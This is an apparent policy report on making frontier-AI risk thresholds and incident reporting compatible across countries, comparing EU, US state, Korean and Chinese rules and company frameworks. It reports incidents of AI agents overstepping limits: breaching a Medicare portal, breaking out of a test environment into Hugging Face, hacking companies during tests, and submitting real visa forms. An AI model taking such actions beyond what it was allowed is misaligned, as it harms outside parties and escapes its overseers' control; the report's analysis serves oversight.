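# Making AI risk thresholds compatible across countries and sharing incident experience

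## What thresholds and incident reports do, and why both cross borders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Typically one company builds it in one country, tests it before release, and then offers it almost everywhere. The same round of testing has to cover every country where the model is offered, although the company answers to a different government in each. Governments and developers rely on thresholds and incident reports to keep such models within tolerable limits. A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards, reporting or a halt. An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or exceeded the limits set for it.

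A model's flaws are present wherever it runs. If an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) gets around its restrictions in one country, it can do the same in others, where people may never have heard of the first case. Even the government directly affected may hear late. An agent from OpenAI, a US company, breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

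### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary comes mostly from older safety fields. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines harm as any injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. People also use "hazard" more loosely for a dangerous property of the system itself. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. In the OECD's example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a bigger risk if many people live nearby. Similarly, an AI model that can find flaws in software is the same hazard everywhere, but the risk depends on who can use it and which systems it can access.

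An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, or protecting its weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

### What a threshold can measure

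The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the three main kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, for instance "more than 10²⁵ operations". A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm. In the standard example, from aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

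Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The model can break into well-defended company networks unaided, and the developer gives it only to forty vetted security firms. A country with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ has no reason to examine it. A country with a capability threshold for automated attacks on defended networks demands safeguards. A country with a risk threshold has to estimate the likely damage from giving the model to those forty firms, and may well allow the release. All three have applied their rules correctly. Companies' thresholds can differ in the same way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model can reach OpenAI's threshold for cyberattack capability without reaching Google DeepMind's, which depends on additional expected harm.

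None of the three kinds of threshold is clearly the best. Compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, since better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, and some very large models are harmless. Risk is closest to what people care about but the hardest to estimate. Capability sits between the two, which is largely why the Frontier Model Forum found it the most common choice in company frameworks. At a meeting of specialists in early 2025, described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, several participants identified translating one kind of threshold into another as a problem in its own right. They also warned that a precise-looking probability can hide a value judgement about how safe is safe enough.

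### What "interoperable" covers

Governments could deal with mismatched thresholds in several ways, which differ in how much each government gives up. With identical rules, every country adopts the same threshold in the same words. A common floor is weaker, because countries or companies share a minimum and anyone may be stricter. Anterola and colleagues add a shared measurement procedure to their floor, which is sensible because two companies that test differently can both claim to meet the same minimum. Under mutual recognition, the rules may stay different, but one authority accepts another's assessment as meeting its own rules. Comparability alone requires the least, since each side only states its results in terms the other can understand, and neither promises to act on them.

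Thresholds are interoperable when authorities in different regimes can compare and rely on them, even if they are not identical. A common floor with shared measurement qualifies, and so does mutual recognition. Comparability alone is not enough, because a regulator in Seoul who can read a Californian test result still needs grounds for trusting it. Official usage is looser. The OECD applies the word to shared definitions that leave each country free to decide what it regulates. In 2024, the G7 countries promised to make their approaches more interoperable "while recognizing that approaches and policy instruments may vary". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) discusses this pledge alongside the network of national AI safety institutes formed in 2024, one of whose aims was mutual recognition of national risk assessments.

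The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three drawbacks of close coordination between countries. It limits sovereignty, can take years when countries have different priorities, and leaves less room for regulatory experiments. Experiments matter especially here because nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be, and countries that try different ones may find out sooner if their results are published in a form others can use. Without coordination, though, firms can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position that fits most current proposals: regulation need not be identical everywhere, but somebody has to attend to the gaps that open when companies develop a model in one place and people use it in another.

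### Incidents, near misses and what people do about them

Definitions of an incident vary. The OECD's definition requires actual harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), uses the term "control incident" when an AI agent, without instructions from anyone, does something serious that breaches the limits its operator set. The action does not have to harm an outsider, and it does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information, a control incident originates with the AI system.

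Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case from May and August 2026 in which an AI model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing the model and had told it to fill in a practice copy of the form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. The case looks very much like a control incident, but under the OECD's definition it is probably only a hazard, because it is hard to point to any harm. Two databases built on these definitions would list it under different headings, or one would leave it out.

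A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The visa case would have been a near miss if a network filter had blocked the model before it reached the live site.

After something goes wrong, people may do three separate things about it, which are easy to confuse. In a presentation at a US government workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguished them roughly as follows.

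| | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Among many parties | Industry, researchers, governments |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the event, within a set period | Usually from company to authority | Regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Among many parties | The company's own teams, affected parties |

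The direction of reporting matters most for the cross-border problem, because a formal report goes only to one authority. A developer in another country learns nothing from it unless that authority or the company passes the lesson on. The presentation also warned against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond, and against designing sharing channels that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The second warning comes from an industry body with an interest in light duties, but the worry is reasonable, because engineers will share fewer notes if they fear that every exchange counts as a legal notification.

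### Why thresholds need incident evidence

Setting a threshold such as "can automate attacks on defended networks" means predicting that models below it are tolerable as they are, and that models above it are tolerable only with certain safeguards. Incidents are evidence about both predictions. If a model below the threshold causes serious harm, the threshold is too high or measures the wrong thing. If a model above it causes harm with the safeguards running, the safeguards are weaker than people assumed.

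An absence of reported incidents may mean that the safeguards work, that the danger never existed, or that nobody was looking. Records of near misses help distinguish these cases, since many blocked attempts suggest that the danger was real and the safeguard worked.

So far, most thresholds rest on very little evidence of this sort. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They describe their inputs as illustrative and list historical incident data among the evidence that should replace them. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. Participants at the OECD's meeting also cited the shortage of past incidents as a reason why AI thresholds cannot simply use the probabilities used in aviation. Others objected that people began discussing thresholds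 for the nuclear industry when it was still new.

Incident reports also depend on compatible thresholds. A report that a model rated "High" has failed is of little use to a developer whose own scale has no "High" or defines it differently. To judge whether the lesson applies, the developer needs to know what the model could do, how its makers tested it and which safeguards were on, in terms that match the developer's own.

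Evidence from incidents is much weaker when countries don't share it. Suppose a failure occurs at random, on average once in ten million sessions, and five countries each have two million sessions a year. Each country then has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the failure that year. A single case is easy to dismiss as a fluke, so suppose nobody investigates until they have seen two. The chance that at least one of the five countries sees two or more is about 8 percent. If they pool their reports, the chance of seeing two or more rises to about 26 percent. These numbers are invented and real failures tend to cluster, but pooling will generally help with rare events.

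Thresholds are also less effective when only one country applies them. A strict limit does little to protect that country's citizens if a comparable model, released elsewhere without safeguards, can reach their hospitals and banks over the internet.

This argument has a limit, because nobody can wait for a series of engineered pandemics to calibrate a threshold for biological weapons. Thresholds for the worst harms will have to rest mainly on evaluations and on reasoning about how an attack would unfold. Incident evidence can still show whether the surrounding assumptions hold, such as whether access controls keep out the people they are meant to.

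### From Seoul to the incidents of 2026

Companies first made a joint promise about thresholds on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which included Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and the large US developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, says the frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised to check how close their models were to those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model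 if no safeguard could keep the risk below them.

The wording left much of today's incompatibility in place. A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used or other factors, so long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. It was to take advice, as appropriate, from its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The text gave no such role to other countries where people would use the model. It was even less specific about incidents, with only a general promise to work toward information sharing.

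Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments but said that thresholds needed to be interoperable, and that experience needed to be shared widely so that "mistakes do not repeat again and again" across companies and countries. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

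The EU's AI Act of 2024, followed in 2025 by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, gave frontier developers legal duties on both risk and incident reporting, but legislators acted separately and their definitions do not match. The mismatch became visible in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper had asked.

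By September, twenty-two leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and for states to explore an international institution that could convene them when a model crosses a capability threshold. The United States and China did not sign, but days later they agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed a reporting pilot for willing countries (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026).

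A declaration followed in Paris on 10 November, acknowledging that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone (Dutch government, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed an accompanying Paris Call, promising shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

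## Thresholds now in force in laws and company frameworks

Laws on frontier models mostly work in two steps. A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. A threshold for dangerous abilities or harm then determines what precautions a covered model needs, and legislators have largely left developers to write this second threshold. The compute figures are exact and easy to compare across borders, but the thresholds that could delay or restrict a release are in company documents and are much vaguer.

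### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failures could spread widely through the EU's market. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is this capable. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

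The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its facilities against cyberattack, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a ZDNet Korea overview of frontier rules. These duties began in August 2025. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to enforce them and penalise developers began a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

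The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can choose to sign to demonstrate compliance, goes somewhat further. It requires signatories to give the EU AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

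The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of harm. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. The developer then judges, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead until further safeguards make it acceptable. Developers must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code specifies the form of a threshold but lets each signatory choose its level, so two companies could follow the procedure faithfully and set quite different tiers.

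### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains such a model, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models above 10²⁶ FLOP whose training had cost more than $100 million, but late amendments replaced this test with California's two classes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

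New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified text, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. 김 reports that the state has already begun registering companies.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places most of its duties on large developers. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Smaller frontier developers must publish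 a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This is only part of a risk threshold, because it quantifies severity but not likelihood. A developer could read "foreseeable and material" as a probability of one in a hundred or one in a million.

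The definition also covers only certain kinds of incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang uses a model for help but directs a cyberattack itself, the damage appears to fall outside the definition, even if it exceeds $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

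The amended New York law requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It penalises the developer for not complying with its own framework, but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 works the same way, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Both laws give companies an incentive to promise less, so that they have less to violate. New York partly addresses this by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

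### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), its safety duties for large-scale AI apply only when a system meets three conditions: its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP, it uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign developers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to help with the submission.

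*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions. Enforcement is also light. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, after which it can fine only companies that ignore an order to comply, by at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The title of Min's article on the draft rules, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, suggests that the law was designed to be weak.

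The ministry is still working out how to count training compute. Under a draft notice from summer 2026, all computing related to training counts toward the total, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), except computing that did not materially improve performance. Anyone who substantially modifies a model so that it meets the conditions takes on all the duties. The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). It argues that a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model would be responsible for the original training data and test results without being able to see them, while the original developer would have no duties because its own model was below the threshold. This gap looks real, though BSA has an obvious interest in lighter duties. The EU avoids part of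 the problem by generally treating a firm that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The ministry also set up a working group in March 2026 to reconsider parts of the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to review whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

### China and the jurisdictions without a binding threshold

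China's main document on frontier risk is advisory. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The update refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also covers catastrophic risks and openly released models in more detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the added detail on open models to how quickly Chinese developers have spread them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, and some of these services need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Those rules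 depend on a service's public influence, not on training compute.

China has no equivalent of the EU AI Office. Many ministries and security agencies have a stake in frontier AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate its risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The US federal government is in a similar position. A June 2026 executive order began a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risk, but companies take part voluntarily. Australia has announced that it will legislate for independent evaluations and incident reports, but has not yet decided exactly which models the law will cover.

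### What companies promise in their own frameworks

The laws refer back to company frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters a great deal. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. The table paraphrases those thresholds and the same frameworks' thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research.

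| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: for example, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
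| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; a higher level covers novel weapons worse than past catastrophes | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous novel one, or completes the work without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
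| Automated AI research | Speeds up progress so that two years' worth happens in one | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: for example, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress over historical rates, or fully automates a research team's work at similar cost |

Anthropic's column has no entry for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy described the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a potentially serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting either. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, and its separate compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence, but no cyber result automatically triggers safeguards under its main policy.

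Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm despite their different wording, so a shared minimum at that level looks feasible. An assessor applying OpenAI's level only has to show what the model can do, while one applying Google DeepMind's also has to estimate how much harm would occur without generative AI and how much the model adds. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at either of the other companies.

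On biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by training, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. A biology graduate with no money and a rich group with no scientists need different kinds of help, so a model could easily be useful to one and not the other. The three companies agree most closely on automated research. They all refer in some way to the speed of AI progress, and Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum based on that speed which already covers each company's wording.

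In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, looked beyond these companies at twelve published safety policies. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight and a specified frequency for evaluations in nine. All twelve had some mechanism for accountability. These counts don't show how precise the halting conditions are.

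Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the commitments in more detail, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that many of the missing commitments are feasible.

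Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Company thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. In the graders' scheme, the rest of the framework depends on the risk tolerance. The developer pairs an indicator of danger, such as a test score, with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching one, and the developer uses a risk model to show that the pair keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't check whether a pair is strict enough and will struggle to notice when a company loosens it.

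Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. That is reasonable for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

Companies could reasonably dispute their exact percentages, because SaferAI's criteria follow a framework that its own researchers had helped to propose, scoring involved judgement, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The assessment also predates Anthropic's version 3.0. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check the documents for a number.

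### One model under every regime

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning, and offers it worldwide in early 2027. The model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary company networks, but a person must choose the targets and direct the attack.

| Regime | Over the threshold? | What follows for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, at five times the figure | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting; a Code signatory also has to place the model in a cyber tier |
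| California | No, at half the figure | No frontier-model duties |
| New York | No, at half the figure | No frontier-model duties |
| South Korea | No, because it fails the compute condition | No safety duties for large-scale AI, whatever the model can do |
| China | No compute threshold exists | Advisory guidance, and possibly a security assessment as a public service |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably High | Safeguards before release |
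| Google DeepMind's framework | Depends on the estimate of added harm | Safeguards if the estimate is severe |
| Anthropic's main policy | No cyber threshold exists | Testing, with no automatic safeguards |

The three governments with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not consider the model's cyberattack risk, because it was trained with less compute than that. The EU would, but only because its threshold is lower. A version of the same model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below the EU threshold too, and would be covered only if the Commission chose to designate it. The company frameworks instead assess what the model can do or what harm it adds, so they would give the same result whether training had taken 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

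Now suppose the developer uses another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. New York and California both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so the model reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and becomes a frontier model in both states. The developer has to cover it in its framework and publish a report on it. The hacking ability may still not count as a catastrophic risk there, because a person directs the attacks. In South Korea, the model now meets the compute condition, and the ministry would have to consider the other two conditions.

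### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A developer can know a model's training compute before training ends, and can estimate it roughly before training starts, because the calculation uses two numbers from the training plan. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. New York makes use of this early estimate by including developers that have started training and intend to exceed the compute threshold. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then somebody may already have stolen or misused it.

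Outsiders can also verify compute fairly easily, and a compute threshold exempts most small companies because few can afford a training run of this size.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the same ability takes less compute to reach over time. If an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the required amount halves every year, a developer could stay under the American and Korean thresholds almost immediately, and under the European one after about three years and four months. The halving rate is invented, but with any steady improvement, a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover large models instead of dangerous ones. Developers can also aim to finish training just below the threshold.

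Training thresholds also have trouble covering the computing done after the main training run. A law can count reinforcement learning, as New York's does, but it is much harder to count the computing a model does when someone uses it, which can also improve its results considerably. A model given an hour to work out how to break into a network may succeed where it would have failed in a minute, even though the computing used to train it is the same.

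Experts disagree about how much weight these problems deserve. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that the OECD, Oxford researchers and others ran in autumn 2024. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and roughly a quarter of those who gave their sector, and nearly a third of those who gave a country lived in the United States. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

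Survey participants most favoured thresholds that outsiders can verify (average score 1.56). They strongly opposed thresholds set only by AI companies (−1.43) and mildly opposed those set only by governments (−0.42). They generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes. They were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute. Participants from business slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Participants widely agreed, however, that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

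Compute thresholds work best as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The filter can wrongly include a harmless large model or miss a dangerous small one. The EU can correct both mistakes, because developers can object to their model's inclusion and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. South Korea's extra conditions can exclude harmless large models but can't add dangerous small ones. California and New York have no way to add them either, and they exempt smaller companies from most duties even when the model is large.

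The figures may also diverge further, because different bodies control them. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new act of parliament, and South Korea's is set in a government decree. New York's is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it, although from 2028 the supervising office must include any recommended updates in its annual report.

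## Converting different thresholds into a common measure

Authorities can use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but those in different countries still need a way to compare what they find. Anterola and colleagues try to express capability thresholds like OpenAI's and harm thresholds like Google DeepMind's in one unit, expected harm per year. Their method works well for finding where two assessors disagree about cyberattacks, but its dollar figures are too uncertain to serve as limits. For automated AI research, they measure the speed of AI progress instead of harm.

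### The expected-harm calculation

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success, or E[H] = N × P × h. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They assumed ten gangs making 200 attacks a year each, a success rate of 6.4 percent and damage of $0.8 million per success. That comes to 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that ransoms would bring in about $210,000 per gang member before costs, which seemed plausible, if a little low.

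Anterola and colleagues extend the calculation to a whole category of harm:

1. List the ways in which people could use the model to cause harm. They call each one a pathway.
2. For each pathway, estimate N, P and h without AI and multiply them. This is the baseline.
3. Estimate the same three numbers with the model available to the public, multiply them, and subtract the baseline.
4. Add up the differences across all the pathways.
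5. Multiply the total by an exposure factor, which depends on how openly the developer releases the model.

Public access through the developer's servers has an exposure factor of 1, and restricting access lowers it. Publishing the weights can raise it above 1, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

An assessor can put a capability threshold on the same scale as a harm threshold by estimating how much the capability changes the number of attempted attacks (N) or the probability that each succeeds (P). For example, if a model can automate an attack, criminals can make more attempts or succeed more often. The resulting estimate is in the unit that Google DeepMind's threshold already uses.

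### Cyberattacks in dollars

Anterola and colleagues take their baseline from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global cybersecurity spending figures. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but that figure excludes losses they did not report to it.

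They then divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks that compromise a whole country's systems. To estimate what AI adds, they assume that anyone can use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April 2026. Four of the ten pathways illustrate the calculation.

| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
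|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| All ten pathways | | | | | $67.9 billion |

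Anterola and colleagues compare the total of $67.9 billion with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the Californian and New York laws. To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what it would be with public access. Working backward, if 1.5 percent of the exposure causes $1 billion of added harm, full public access causes about $67 billion, which differs from the total because of rounding.

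Everything scales with the baseline, so its wide interval carries straight through to the answer.

| Baseline | Added harm with public access | Exposure that keeps added harm at $1 billion | Added harm with vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | $0.06 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% | $0.63 billion |

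Public access puts the harm far above the $1 billion line in every row. Filtering dangerous requests while leaving access open would still result in $39.3 billion of harm on the central baseline, and publishing the weights would double the figure for public access to $135.8 billion. The harm falls below the line only if the company vets customers or keeps the model in-house.

### How far to trust the figures

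Most of the inputs are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten pathways so that the baseline would sum to $500 billion, and they have no source for the exposure factors, which determine whether vetting is good enough. The calculation assumes that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1 percent for the least skilled attackers but only to 9 percent for the most skilled, who can pose as legitimate customers. If exposure under vetting were a little over three times as high, vetted access would also be above the line. An auditor could test the assumed factors with data on how often identity checks fail or accounts get stolen.

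How the calculation treats existing criminals matters at least as much. It counts only the extra attempts, so people who were already phishing keep their old success rate of 10 percent, even though they can use the model too. If the higher success rates applied to every attempt in the six pathways where AI improves them, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from simple crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

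A more serious problem is that the total depends very little on the ability that worries people, which is carrying out a long attack from start to finish. The 60 percent success rate for ransomware comes from models attempting such an attack in a cyber range, a simulated company network. A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other simple crimes. Much weaker models are therefore also far above the $1 billion line, so a regulator can't use it to identify which new model needs attention. The 60 percent figure is also doubtful, because multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent for what should be the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues don't resolve the difference.

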